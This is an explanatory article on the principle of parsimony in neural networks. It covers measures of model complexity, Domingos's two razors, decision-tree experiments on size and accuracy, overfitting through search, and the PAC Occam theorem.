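# The principle of parsimony in neural network design: model complexity, generalisation and the Occam argument

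## What counts as a simple network, and why prefer one?

In neural network design, the principle of parsimony is the rule that one should choose the simpler of two networks that do about equally well on new data. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), a textbook, describes the usual machine-learning version as a heuristic that, other things being equal, favours models with fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

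The rule descends from Occam's razor, named after William of Ockham, a fourteenth-century English friar and philosopher. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William of Ockham*, the familiar wording, that one must not multiply entities beyond necessity, appears nowhere in his texts, but he did hold that nobody should posit a further sort of entity unless reason, experience or Scripture requires it. The idea is older than Ockham. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* quotes Aristotle preferring the demonstration that needs fewer postulates, and Newton admitting no more causes of natural things than suffice to explain their appearances. Those versions concern how many things or causes a theory assumes. Statisticians applied the razor to formulas and mostly took simplicity to mean a small number of adjustable parameters, and it reached neural networks in that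 form.

### A small network and a large one

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. For example, a network might sort scanned handwritten digits into ten classes, 0 to 9. Its input is the 784 brightness values of a 28 by 28 pixel image. A layer of hidden units sits between the input and the ten output units. Each hidden unit has its own weight for every brightness value. It multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the products and one more number, the bias, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The ten output units, one per class, combine the hidden units' outputs in the same way but without the cut-off at zero, and the prediction is the class with the highest sum. This network is fully connected, meaning that every unit has a weight for every value in the layer before it. Its parameters are the weights and biases.

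The small network, with 100 hidden units, has 784 × 100 = 78,400 weights and 100 biases in the first layer, and 100 × 10 = 1,000 weights and 10 biases in the output layer, for a total of 79,510 parameters. The large network, with 1,000 hidden units, has 784,000 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 10 = 795,010. The two differ only in the width of the hidden layer. MNIST, the collection of digits on which beginners usually train networks of this kind, has 60,000 training images, so even the small network is over-parameterised on it, meaning that it has more parameters than training examples.

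Training starts from random parameter values. A program runs the network on images that people have already labelled with the correct class (the training data) and computes a loss, a number that grows as the outputs get further from the correct answers. It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this process thousands of times. The training error is the share of training images that the network still classifies wrongly at the end.

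A low training error is not enough, because the user wants correct answers on new images. Generalisation is how well a trained model does on new data from the same source as its training data. Designers cannot measure the error on every image the source might produce, so they keep some labelled images out of training and measure the error on those, which is called the test error. The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's error on new data and its error on the training data. If the small network misclassified 1 per cent of its training images and 3 per cent of the held-back ones, the estimated gap would be two percentage points. Deep Learning with Python points out that designers directly control only how well the model fits the training data, so they can influence generalisation only indirectly.

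### The U-shaped curve

A model that fits its training data well may still do poorly on new data, because any finite sample contains chance patterns. Dive into Deep Learning's *Model Selection, Underfitting and Overfitting* gives the example of a search for genetic markers of dementia. Even with several hundred thousand hospital records, some associations in the records will not hold for other people. A model that has fitted such chance patterns has overfitted, and its test error is much higher than its training error. A model underfits when it is too rigid to follow even the real pattern, so both errors are high. Burges (1998), in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition*, compares an overfitted model to a botanist with a photographic memory who decides that a new tree is not a tree because its leaf count differs from that of every tree she has seen. Her lazy brother,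 who calls anything green a tree, illustrates underfitting.

Suppose a designer trains a series of digit networks on the same images, with 1 hidden unit, then 2, 5, 10 and so on, and plots training and test error against size. The classical expectation is that the test error will follow a U-shaped curve. A network with one hidden unit has to sort ten digits by a single weighted sum of the pixels, so it underfits and does badly on training and test images alike. On this view, both errors fall as the designer adds units. The training error keeps falling until it reaches zero, while the test error falls more slowly, flattens out, and then climbs as the networks overfit. The best size is at the bottom of the U.

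Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, explain the U shape by splitting the error on new data into two parts. Both are defined relative to a model class, the set of all functions that an architecture can express as its parameters vary. The approximation error is the error of the best function in the class, and the estimation error is the additional error of the function that training produces. Suppose the best function a 20-unit network can express gets 6 per cent of new images wrong, and training produces one that gets 7 per cent wrong. The approximation error is then 6 points and the estimation error 1 point. A much wider network might contain a function that gets only 1 per cent wrong, while training on the same limited sample produces one that gets 9 per cent wrong, so the errors are 1 and 8 points. Enlarging the class lowers the approximation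 error and, on the classical view, raises the estimation error, and the U-shaped curve is the sum of the two.

HSF Training's *Under and overfitting*, a lesson for physicists, tells students to add layers or units to a network that underfits and to cut the parameters of one that overfits until their number is nearly minimal, a step it likens to Occam's razor. Textbooks long treated it as settled that test error rises on the right-hand side of the U-shaped curve. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, quotes a standard textbook's warning that "a model with zero training error is overfit to the training data". In very large networks, however, test error often falls a second time.

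### Three reasons for the principle

People recommend smaller networks for three kinds of reason. The first is accuracy, because a network with less freedom to fit the noise in its training sample should err less on new data. The second is intelligibility, because people can more easily follow, check and explain a model with few parts. The third is resource use, because more parameters take more memory, time and energy in training and in use. In *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) examine these reasons separately for scientific models in general. This separation is useful because only the accuracy argument predicts anything about errors on new data. The other two give a reason to choose the smaller of two networks with equal errors, and would hold even if simplicity had no effect on accuracy.

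The claim that a simpler network is better when accuracy is equal therefore differs from the claim that a simpler network is likely to be more accurate. In the late 1990s, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos treated them as two separate razors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes an epistemic razor, which makes it rational to believe the simpler theory, from a methodological one, which makes it rational to adopt it for working purposes, and notes that the two need different justifications.

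The reasons for preferring simplicity also rely on different senses of "simple". Dubova and colleagues distinguish parsimony by constraints, which is a lack of flexibility to fit different patterns of data, from parsimony by components, which is a small number of meaningful parts. They discuss accuracy mostly in terms of constraints and intelligibility mostly in terms of components. The two kinds of parsimony can differ greatly within one theory. Quantum electrodynamics, the physical theory of light and matter, has many theoretical components yet makes extremely precise predictions. "Simple" has an even wider range of meanings when applied to neural networks.

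### What "simple" can mean

Parameters can be counted from the architecture alone, before training. The count describes a model class, so every function that the large network can express has the same count, 795,010. It ignores what the parameters do. *Beyond linear regression* (2022), a review of models for brain data, points out that a linear and a non-linear model with the same number of parameters come out equally complex, although the non-linear one can often express more. The same is true of a model that uses only a few of its input features and one that puts weight on 500 of them. In *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020) mention an extreme case, a model whose prediction is the sum of its parameters. With a thousand parameters, it can still only predict a constant, as it could with one.

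Capacity, which is how flexibly a model class can fit arbitrary labels, is meant to fix this. Its best-studied measure is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling each point +1 or −1 (eight ways for three points), it contains a function that produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. Burges illustrates this with straight lines in a plane, where a line labels everything on one side +1 and everything on the other −1. Lines can shatter three points that form a triangle, but no arrangement of four, so their VC dimension is 3. For the hyperplanes that play the same role in n dimensions, it is n + 1. A single unit that separates 784-pixel images into two classes therefore has a VC dimension of 785, which is also its number of parameters (784 weights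 and a bias), although the two measures do not agree for every model class.

A counterexample due to Levin and Denker, which Burges works through, rules that out. The classifiers that label a number x with +1 if sin(ωx) is positive and with −1 otherwise have one parameter, ω, but infinite VC dimension. However many points are placed at 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, and however they are labelled, some ω classifies them all correctly. That ω is π times a whole number whose last digit is 1 and whose other digits, read from right to left, are 1 for each point labelled −1 and 0 for each point labelled +1. For three points with the labels −1, +1, −1 the number is 1011, so ω = 1011π. At x = 0.1 the sine has the argument 101.1π, which is equivalent to 1.1π because a sine wave repeats every 2π, and the sine is negative. At x = 0.01 the argument is 10.11π, equivalent to 0.11π, and the sine is positive.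 At x = 0.001 it is 1.011π, and the sine is negative.

The recipe works for any number of points. Multiplying by the point's position moves the decimal place until the digit for that point is in the units column. The sine is negative if that digit is 1, because the whole part is then odd, and positive if it is 0, because the whole part is then even. The digits further left add only multiples of ten, which are even, and the final 1 keeps the argument away from multiples of π, where the sine is zero. MLweb's *Function classes with infinite VC-dimension*, a teaching page with a full proof, describes this as a slalom, in which a wave of the right frequency always passes above the points with one label and below the points with the other.

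The same example shows that VC dimension can also mislead. The sine family has infinite VC dimension, but Burges notes that it cannot shatter four equally spaced points, because no wave gives them the labels +1, +1, −1, +1. Infinite VC dimension means only that, for any number of points, the family can shatter at least one set of that size.

VC dimension, like the parameter count, is a property of a class of networks and doesn't measure the complexity of any one member. Suppose that someone trains the large network twice, from different random starting values, and treats the two trained networks as a class. For any one image this class gives at most two different answers, so on a two-way question it can shatter at most one point. Its VC dimension is therefore at most 1, although each member still has 795,010 parameters. Sterkenburg and colleagues make the general point that a class of low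 capacity can consist entirely of individually complex models. Conversely, Allerbo and Schön (2026) observe in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* that a complex model can always produce a simple function, for instance when all its parameters are zero. The large network then returns ten zeros for every image.

### Measures of a trained network

The remaining measures apply to a network after training. The oldest is the size of the weights, usually measured as the sum of their squares. A slight change in the image can change a single unit's output only slightly if the unit's weights are small, but can change it a lot if they are large. Burges gives an exact version for two classes that a flat boundary can separate. If the weights are scaled so that the nearest examples on either side get the outputs +1 and −1, the width of the empty strip between the classes is 2 divided by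 the length of the weight vector. A length of 0.5 therefore gives a strip 4 units wide, and a length of 4 gives a strip half a unit wide.

Weight size describes a parameter setting, and many settings can produce the same function. In the small network, multiplying one hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its ten outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's answer to every possible image unchanged. The unit passes positive totals through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so its output becomes exactly ten times larger, and the smaller outgoing weights cancel the increase. But if the squares of the incoming weights and bias added up to 1 before, and those of the outgoing weights did too, the unit's contribution to the sum of squares rises from 2 to 100.01. If the other 99 hidden units started out alike and are rescaled in the same way, the total rises from 200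 to 10,001, so by this measure the network has become far more complex while computing the same function.

The description length of a model is the number of bits needed to write it down in a code fixed in advance. Wilson uses this definition and points out that the file size of a stored model gives a usable upper limit. One can describe either a particular parameter setting or the function itself, which may have a shorter description. In both cases the length depends on the code chosen. Suppose that after training only 40,000 of the large network's parameters are non-zero, while all of the small network's are. One reasonable code spends 32 bits on every parameter. Another equally reasonable code skips the zeros and spends 52 bits on each remaining parameter, 32 for its value and 20 for its position, since 20 bits are enough to number a million positions.

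| Network | 32 bits for every parameter | 52 bits for each non-zero parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Small, no zeros | 2,544,320 bits | 4,134,520 bits |
| Large, 40,000 non-zero | 25,440,320 bits | 2,080,000 bits |

The small network's description is a tenth as long as the large one's under the plain code, but about twice as long under the code that skips zeros. Neither code is wrong, but the code has to be fixed before training. Otherwise one could choose a code after training in which the single digit 0 stands for the resulting network, and every network would have a one-bit description. This requirement does not determine which code to use. For this reason, Sterkenburg and colleagues hold that no fact independent of the encoding settles which individual models are simple.

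The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a partial reply from information theory, which is that certain measures of this kind become independent of the language of description in the limit. The relevant measure is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the object. A program in one language runs in another if it is preceded by a translator. The translator has a fixed length, so the shortest programs in the two languages can differ by no more than that length, however large the object is. This helps with very long descriptions, but not much with two networks whose lengths differ by less than the translator's. Nobody can compute the shortest program in any case, which is why Wilson works with file sizes.

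Description length also explains how the sine family can fit so many labelings with one parameter, which stores the labels in its digits. In the worked example above, ω used one decimal digit for each label. *Real numbers, data science and chaos* (2019) extends the trick from labels to whole data sets, and fits any of them with one parameter whose value may run to tens of thousands of digits.

Effective dimension asks how many of a network's parameters the training data have actually determined. Start from a trained network and consider how sharply the loss rises as one moves the parameters away from their final values. In some directions it rises steeply, so the data fix the parameters closely there; in others it hardly changes, and the parameters could have ended up almost anywhere. The steepness in each independent direction is an eigenvalue, written λ, of the matrix of second derivatives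 of the loss, the Hessian. Maddox and colleagues define the effective dimension as

N = Σ λ / (λ + α),

where the sum runs over all the eigenvalues and α is a positive constant that sets what counts as steep. A direction with λ far above α contributes almost 1, and a direction with λ far below it almost nothing.

If a model has four parameters, eigenvalues 100, 10, 0.1 and 0.01, and α = 1, the contributions are 100/101 = 0.990, 10/11 = 0.909, 0.1/1.1 = 0.091 and 0.01/1.01 = 0.010. They add up to 2.0, so the data have in effect determined two of the four parameters. The total depends on α, and with α = 0.01 the same eigenvalues give about 3.4. This way of counting parameters came into statistics with Cleveland's work on curve smoothing in 1979, and David MacKay applied it to neural networks in 1992. Maddox and colleagues explain its appeal by proving that, in a linear model with k parameters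 and a smaller number n of examples, the data leave the parameters exactly as uncertain as before in k − n directions. A linear model with 1,000 parameters and 200 examples has 800 such directions.

Effective dimension describes a parameter setting together with the data that produced it. As with weight size, rescaling a parameter can change it even though the model still computes the same function. If one step of a new parameter equals ten steps of the old one behind the eigenvalue 0.1, the eigenvalue becomes 10, because curvature grows with the square of the step. Its contribution rises from 0.091 to 0.909, and the effective dimension goes from 2.0 to 2.8. Maddox and colleagues accept this and compare only models parameterised in the same way. Effective dimension also disagrees with capacity on the sine family. The curve sin(ωx) has one parameter and hence one eigenvalue, so its effective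 dimension at the best fit is always below 1, while the VC dimension of the family is infinite.

Finally, there is the complexity of the learned function, regardless of which parameters produce it. A network of the kind above computes a function made of flat pieces that join at creases, so its complexity can be measured by the number of pieces or by how smoothly the output varies. The rescaling trick does not affect such measures, because it leaves the function unchanged. Allerbo and Schön also include here the effective number of parameters, as defined by the statistician Bradley Efron, which reflects how much the fitted values change when the training data change. For example, a nearest-neighbour method predicts the average value of the κ closest training examples. If one example's value shifts by 1, the prediction at that point shifts by 1/κ, so the total over n examples is n/κ. With 1,000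 examples, that is 1,000 if the method copies the single nearest one, and 1 if it averages all of them and predicts the same value everywhere. However, measuring the learned function may reveal little about the class it came from, and the flat pieces cannot simply be counted for networks with hundreds of inputs.

"Prefer the simpler model" therefore "has no determinate content on its own", as Sterkenburg and colleagues put it, until someone names the measure. Two of the measures can be used to compare the small and large networks before any training. The small network has fewer parameters, and its capacity cannot be higher, because the large network can express everything the small one can if 900 of its hidden units have outgoing weights of zero. The other measures can be applied only after training, and they may not favour the small network. When Maddox and colleagues widened an image network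 beyond the point at which its training loss was already low, its effective dimension went down. A designer who chooses the small network has chosen the smaller model class, but would have to measure whether the trained function is also simpler.

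## What did Domingos argue, and does the evidence support it?

In 1998 Pedro Domingos told a data-mining conference in New York that his colleagues were using Occam's razor in two different ways, and that only one of them was sound. Data mining is the search for useful patterns in large databases, and many of its programs were designed to favour small models. An attendee recalled in Abbott Analytics' *In Praise of Simpler Models* (2006) that the talk agitated a usually calm crowd and that there was even yelling.

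Domingos stated both versions as rules for choosing between two models, first in *Occam's Two Razors* (1998) and again in a longer journal article the next year. The first razor is to prefer the simpler of two models with the same error on new data, "because simplicity is desirable in itself". The second is to prefer the simpler of two models with the same error on the training data, "because it is likely to have lower generalization error".

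If the small and the large digit network both get 3 per cent of the held-back images wrong, a designer who follows the first razor chooses the small one. If no images were held back and the designer knows only that both networks fit the training images perfectly, a designer who follows the second razor also chooses the small one, but does so expecting it to make fewer mistakes on new images, an expectation that can be wrong.

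Domingos accepted the first razor as essentially correct, but argued that it is really a preference for models that people can understand. In knowledge discovery, people often want the model itself. For example, a hospital that wants to know which patients tend to return after surgery can act on a three-line rule, and its doctors can check the rule against their experience. On this view, a model's size matters only insofar as it affects how easily people can understand it.

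Domingos called the second razor unfounded as a universal principle and demonstrably false, and concluded from a review of the experiments that it also fails as a practical rule of thumb. He warned that people who kept using it would miss better models, and said they should reserve it for the comparatively few applications that suit it. To prevent overfitting, he proposed domain constraints instead, which are conditions a model must meet based on existing knowledge of the subject. For example, a bank might rule out any credit model in which a higher income, all else equal, makes a loan less likely.

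Domingos's papers argue against the claim that fewer parameters bring higher accuracy. He restated his position in 2012 in *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning*, an article of practical advice, where he wrote that there is "no necessary connection" between a model's number of parameters and its tendency to overfit. His examples include the one-parameter sine family and the support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two classes and can in effect have infinitely many parameters without overfitting. He considered the supposed proofs of the second razor circular, and recommended simpler models only because simplicity is a virtue in its own right. He thought this was probably all that Ockham had meant.

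### Every tree that fits the data

A single counterexample refutes a universal principle, but a rule of thumb can still be useful despite many counterexamples if it is right more often than not. In the 1990s researchers tested parsimony mostly on decision trees. A decision tree classifies an example by testing one feature at each node and following the branch that matches the result, until it reaches a leaf that gives the class. A tree's size is its number of nodes, and on a small enough problem a computer can build every tree that fits the data.

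Murphy and Pazzani (1994), in *Exploring the Decision Forest*, built decision trees for examples with five yes-or-no features, X, Y, Z, A and B. An example was positive if X, Y and Z were all true, or if A and B were both true. A tree needs at least 8 nodes to express this rule. In each of 100 trials, they drew 20 of the 32 possible examples at random for training, kept the other 12 for testing, and built every tree that classified all 20 correctly. On average, each trial produced about 12 such trees with 5 nodes and about 5,000 with 13.

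All these trees have zero training error, so if the second razor holds, error on the 12 test examples should rise with tree size. It did from 7 nodes to 16, but 5-node trees were on average more accurate than 4-node trees, and 7-node trees more accurate than 6-node trees. To check whether unrepresentative training sets caused this, Murphy and Pazzani kept only the 69 trials with a normal mix of classes and feature values, and the 5-node trees still beat the 4-node ones. One cause is that no tree with fewer than 8 nodes can express the true rule, so a tree of that size that fits all 20 training examples must be wrong on at least one of the other 12.

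They then ran 1,000 more trials and compared the trees in pairs, which gave results more favourable to simplicity. The smaller of two randomly chosen trees was more likely to be the more accurate one, and apart from a few extreme cases its advantage grew with the difference in size. The smallest tree was also more likely to beat a randomly chosen larger tree than to lose to it, but its odds depended on its size. In the 211 trials where it had 6 nodes, an 8-node tree beat it with probability 0.56 and tied with probability 0.21. In 599 trials the smallest tree had 3, 4, 6 or 7 nodes, and for each of these minimum sizes, trees of some larger size were the most likely to be the most accurate.

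Results on other problems varied. When the true rule was just "A", or "A and B", the smallest trees were the most accurate. On a data set about space shuttle landings, error rose steadily with tree size, but on one about contact lenses, the smallest trees were not always the best. Murphy and Pazzani concluded that the best policy depends on how often a learner encounters complicated rules, and that without that information, a learner should prefer simpler hypotheses. Their experiments support Domingos's case against the universal principle, but not his conclusion about the rule of thumb.

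### Larger trees with the same training fit

Webb (1996), in *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor*, tested the rule of thumb on real data by enlarging finished decision trees without changing how they classified the training examples. He began with C4.5, a standard program for growing trees, which stops splitting the examples once the tree fits them well enough. This can leave large regions that contain no training examples, and the tree gives them the same class as the rest of their leaf. Webb's modified version, C4.5X, looks for these regions and checks whether other training examples suggest a different class.

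His illustration has ten examples with two numerical features, A and B. C4.5 makes one cut, at A = 5, because the three examples on the low side are all positive and the seven on the high side are all negative. No training example has both a low A and a B above 5, so the tree labels that corner positive based only on the three other examples with low A. All five examples with B above 5 are negative. C4.5X scores each label by (P + 1)/(T + 2), where T is the number of examples that share a property and P is how many of them have the label. The positive label, based on the three examples with low A, gets (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.80. The negative label, based on the five with B above 5, gets (5 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 0.86, so C4.5X adds a node that makes the corner negative. The new tree is larger but classifies all ten training examples the same way.

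Webb ran both programs on 13 data sets, most of them medical, and split each at random 100 times into 80 per cent training and 20 per cent test data. C4.5 produces a full tree and a pruned version without the branches that do not seem to help. Webb enlarged both versions, which gave 26 comparisons. The enlarged trees usually had about 50 per cent more nodes. They were significantly more accurate in 15 comparisons and significantly less accurate in two, both on the hypothyroid data, where accuracy fell from 99.51 to 99.46 per cent. The table gives test accuracy for four of the data sets, with the average number of nodes in brackets.

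| Data set | C4.5, unpruned | Unpruned, then enlarged | C4.5, pruned | Pruned, then enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland heart disease | 72.8% (67) | 74.4% (100) | 74.1% (45) | 74.8% (68) |
| Credit rating | 82.2% (118) | 83.0% (178) | 84.1% (51) | 84.6% (78) |
| Pima diabetes | 70.2% (165) | 71.3% (239) | 72.2% (112) | 72.8% (164) |
| Hypothyroid | 99.5% (29) | 99.5% (48) | 99.5% (24) | 99.5% (37) |

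The gains from enlarging are real but small, at most 1.6 percentage points. The same experiment also gives some support to smaller trees, since pruning, which shrinks a tree, made C4.5 more accurate on nine of the 13 data sets and less accurate on only one. On the credit data, pruning added 1.9 points, while enlarging the unpruned tree added only 0.8. Pruning does not cleanly test the second razor, because it can change the training error as well as the size. Still, these figures give no reason to make trees larger for the sake of it, and Webb said so. C4.5X adds a node only where training examples support it. In a later paper, Webb found that pruning and enlarging together gave the best general accuracy.

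Webb also argued that a rule's length cannot in itself affect its accuracy. A rule that covers people "aged 20 to 40" is shorter than one that covers people "aged 20 to 30 or aged 30 to 40", but the two rules mean the same, so they are equally accurate. In his view, the second razor seemed to work because shorter models tend to have other useful qualities, such as being more general.

### Models that vote

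An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, often by a vote. Bagging trains each model on a random resample of the training set and then combines their votes. Domingos found in an earlier study that this often greatly reduces the error of decision trees. Boosting trains models one after another, giving more weight to the examples that earlier models got wrong. A boosted ensemble continues to improve on new data as it gains models, even after its training error has reached zero. From then on, the smaller and larger ensembles have the same training error, which is the case the second razor covers, and the larger one does better on new data.

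A statistics course at Carnegie Mellon teaches that a bag of trees gives the same predictions as a single, much larger tree, whose number of leaves can grow as the number of leaves per tree raised to the power of the number of trees. Matching five trees with 10 leaves each could take a single tree with about 100,000 leaves.

Whether this refutes the second razor depends on the measure of complexity. Elder (2020), in *The Generalization Paradox of Ensembles*, argued for judging a model's complexity by its behaviour rather than its form. He used generalised degrees of freedom, which, like Efron's effective number of parameters, measures sensitivity to the training data. On a problem with two input features, an ensemble of bagged trees was less complex than a single one of its trees, because voting evens out the peculiarities of each tree. By this measure, the more accurate model is also the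 simpler one. But the measure applies only to trained models, so it cannot help a designer choose a model before training, and Elder demonstrated the result on only one small problem.

### The evidence for smaller trees

In *Occam's Razor Just Got Sharper*, Esmeir and Markovitch (2007) argued that earlier experiments had been too limited in scope to settle the dispute. For many real-world data sets, they sampled from all the trees that fit the training data and tested whether size and accuracy were related. Smaller trees were likely to be more accurate, and the correlation was statistically significant in most of the domains. In *Anytime Learning of Decision Trees*, published the same year, they reported that a program that spent extra computing time searching for small trees found better ones for several difficult concepts.

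These findings do not contradict Webb's. Most ways of enlarging a tree amount to arbitrary guesses about regions without data, so a large tree picked more or less at random from those that fit the training data will usually be worse than a small one. Murphy and Pazzani had seen the same pattern in their pairs of trees. Webb, however, added a node only where nearby examples justified it. In practice, a designer compares the outputs of particular learning methods, some of which add complexity for good reason. The correlation that Esmeir and Markovitch found is therefore a reasonable guide only when nothing else is known about the two trees.

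Domingos's own 2012 article describes a case in which the more limited method did better. The data had 64 yes-or-no features, and a randomly generated set of if-then rules determined the class. One learner could express such rules, but naive Bayes could not, because it treats every feature as a separate piece of evidence. With up to 1,000 training examples, naive Bayes was still more accurate, averaged over 100 sets of rules, because the rule learner needed more data to avoid overfitting. Domingos therefore went too far, at least for decision trees, in dismissing the second razor even as a rule of thumb, but he was right that it is not a universal principle.

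### Overfitting as a result of searching

Domingos attributes overfitting to the number of models a learner tries before settling on one, rather than to their complexity. Suppose somebody labels 20 images "yes" or "no" by tossing a coin, so that there is nothing to learn. A person who guesses all 20 labels has a probability of 0.021 of getting at least 15 right, since this happens in 21,700 of the 2^20 = 1,048,576 equally likely outcomes. If 100 people guess independently and we keep only the best answer sheet, it has at least 15 right answers with a probability of about 0.88, because the probability that all 100 fall short is (1 − 0.0207)^100, or about 0.12. The person with that score appears at least 75 per cent accurate but will, on average, get only half of the next batch of labels right.

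This calculation does not depend on how complex the guessers are. The single guesser could be the large digit network with 795,010 random parameters, adapted to answer yes or no, and the 100 guessers could be one-line rules whose answers are unrelated to one another. The network would still have a 2 per cent chance of a misleadingly high score, and the best of the simple rules an 88 per cent chance. The same explanation applies to the sine family. Although the family has only one parameter, a program that can reproduce any labelling of 20 points needs to choose among 2^20 values of ω, one for each possible labelling, so it is picking the best of more than a million models. Lecturers at UMass Amherst (2014) use a separate term, oversearching, for cases where a learner selects worse models as the space it searches grows.

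On this account, complex models overfit more often only because a learner usually finds them through a larger search. Domingos applied this idea in *A Process-Oriented Heuristic for Model Selection* (1998), where he altered CN2, a program that learns if-then rules, to take the search into account when evaluating a set of rules. The altered version was more accurate than the original on a large majority of the data sets. It also produced simpler models, although it was not programmed to prefer them. A refined version, described in *Process-Oriented Estimation of Generalization Error* (1999), was equally accurate with still smaller sets of rules.

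Under this method, the same model has a different expected error depending on how someone found it, an odd consequence that Domingos accepted in *Beyond Occam's Razor*. In the coin example, an answer sheet with 15 right answers deserves some attention if its owner was the only guesser, but hardly any if it was the best of 100, even if the two sheets are identical.

Zahálka and Železný (2011), in *An Experimental Test of Occam's Razor in Classification*, tested Domingos's claim that the risk of overfitting depends on how many models the learner has tested, not on the complexity of the one it selects. Their results, from polynomial classifiers on 30 public data sets, supported the claim at the 0.05 significance level. They also found that the two factors are hard to separate, presumably because more complex polynomials also offer more candidates to test. If complexity and search usually increase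 together, a designer who limits model size also limits the search, so the advice to keep models small can be useful even if its usual explanation is wrong.

The idea is harder to apply to neural networks. A program that grows trees compares separate candidates, which can be counted. Network training shifts all the parameters a little at a time, so it is not obvious how many models have been tried by the end. The count is clear later, when a designer trains 100 versions of a network with different widths and settings and keeps the one with the lowest error on the held-back images. That version's score is too optimistic for the same reason as the best answer sheet's. Domingos gives this warning in his 2012 article and extends it to cross-validation, in which each part of the training data serves in turn as the held-back set.

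### Comprehensibility and neural networks

None of these experiments tests the first razor, which applies only when the errors on new data are already equal. But Domingos's reason for it, that simpler models are easier to understand, may not carry over to neural networks. Smaller trees and rule sets are often easier to understand. A person can read a decision tree with 8 nodes and explain each of its decisions, but would find one of Webb's credit-rating trees with 178 nodes much harder. The small digit network has about a tenth as many parameters as the large one, but nobody can read its 79,510 parameters either, so it is about as opaque.

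A smaller network is a little easier to inspect, because each hidden unit's 784 weights can be displayed as a small picture, and looking through 100 pictures takes less effort than looking through 1,000. But the separate pictures do not show how the outputs of all the units combine to produce a prediction. Comprehensibility could favour a smaller network if it had perhaps a handful of units and inputs that mean something to people. In his 2012 article, Domingos gave sets of rules, not networks, as his example of output that people can understand.

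Some practical reasons for preferring simplicity do apply to neural networks. Webb defended simple hypotheses because they are easier to understand, communicate and use, and simple networks are also easier to use. Google, which still teaches Occam's razor in its machine-learning course, advises beginners to start with one to three input features because this helps them confirm that the model works as intended.

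For rules and trees, the main reason to prefer a simpler model was that people could understand it more easily. For neural networks, the main reason is that a smaller model needs less storage and computation. The relevant measure of simplicity therefore changes from the number of meaningful parts to the number of parameters and the arithmetic they require. Removing any parameter saves a little storage, whereas a network becomes readable, if it ever does, only at sizes far below those of most useful networks.

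## Do learning theorems show that simpler models generalise better?

People often support the second razor with a theorem from *Occam's razor* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth, 1987). The theorem builds on Leslie Valiant's 1984 definition of learning, called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A learner meets the definition if, given enough examples, it will probably find a rule that is approximately right. The user chooses ε, the highest error on new data that still counts as approximately right, and δ, the acceptable probability of exceeding ε because the sample was unrepresentative.

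The four computer scientists proved that a learner meets Valiant's definition if it can always find, in reasonable computing time, a nearly shortest hypothesis that fits all its examples. A hypothesis is one candidate rule for labelling data, such as a particular decision tree or a network with particular parameter values, and its length is its description length.

### Counting the short hypotheses

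The textbook chapter *Occam's Razor* gives a short proof. It assumes that the training examples are drawn independently from the same source as the new data, and that the learner chooses from a finite set of hypotheses, H, which the designer fixed before seeing the examples.

A hypothesis is bad here if its error on new data is above ε. The probability that it labels a random example correctly is below 1 − ε, and the probability that it labels m examples correctly is below (1 − ε)^m. For ε = 0.05, a bad hypothesis has at most a 60 per cent chance of labelling all of 10 examples correctly, and at most a 0.6 per cent chance with 100 examples.

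Any bad hypothesis that happens to fit all the examples could mislead the learner, so what matters is the chance that at least one does. That chance is no larger than the sum of the separate chances. Even if every hypothesis in H were bad, the sum would be at most |H|(1 − ε)^m, where |H| is the number of hypotheses. Since 1 − ε is never more than e^(−ε), the sum stays below δ as long as

m ≥ (1/ε) × (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)),

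a formula that Li, Tromp and Vitányi, in *Sharpening Occam's Razor*, also use. With that many examples, any hypothesis in H that fits them all has an error of at most ε, except with probability δ.

Length matters because few hypotheses can have short descriptions. There are 2^101 − 1 strings of at most 100 bits, so a code can describe at most that many hypotheses in 100 bits or fewer. The natural logarithm of 2^101 is about 70.0. If ε and δ are both 0.05, ln(1/δ) is 3.0, and the learner needs (70.0 + 3.0)/0.05, or about 1,460 examples. Each additional bit doubles the number of hypotheses and requires about 14 more examples. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 adds only about 78 examples.

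The theorem gives useful guarantees for small rule languages. Suppose a doctor describes patients by 20 yes-or-no features and looks for a rule of the form "feature 3 is present and feature 8 is absent". For each feature, a rule can require it to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it, so there are 3^20 possible rules, about 3.5 billion. By the formula, 500 patients are enough for the guarantee, although there are more than a million possible combinations of features.

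The learner only needs a hypothesis whose length grows more slowly than the data, for example in proportion to m^α, where m is the number of training examples and α is below 1. It does not need the shortest hypothesis, which is computationally infeasible to find for many rule languages. With α = 0.5, a hypothesis of about 100 bits might account for 10,000 labels. A table that lists every training example with its label also fits perfectly, but it grows as fast as the data and would not be expected to predict the labels of new examples. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) attributes the good generalisation of compressed models to the same scarcity of short descriptions.

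The formula requires far more examples for neural networks. At 32 bits per parameter, the small digit network takes 2,544,320 bits to write down, so the formula requires about 35 million examples, whereas MNIST has 60,000.

### The objection that any small set will do

Domingos accepted the theorem but denied that it supports the second razor. The proof uses the length of the hypotheses only to limit how many there are. If the designer picked 2^101 very long hypotheses before seeing the data, the same number of examples would give the same guarantee. Judea Pearl had already made this point in 1978, in a paper that Blumer's group built on, and concluded that "[n]o logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility".

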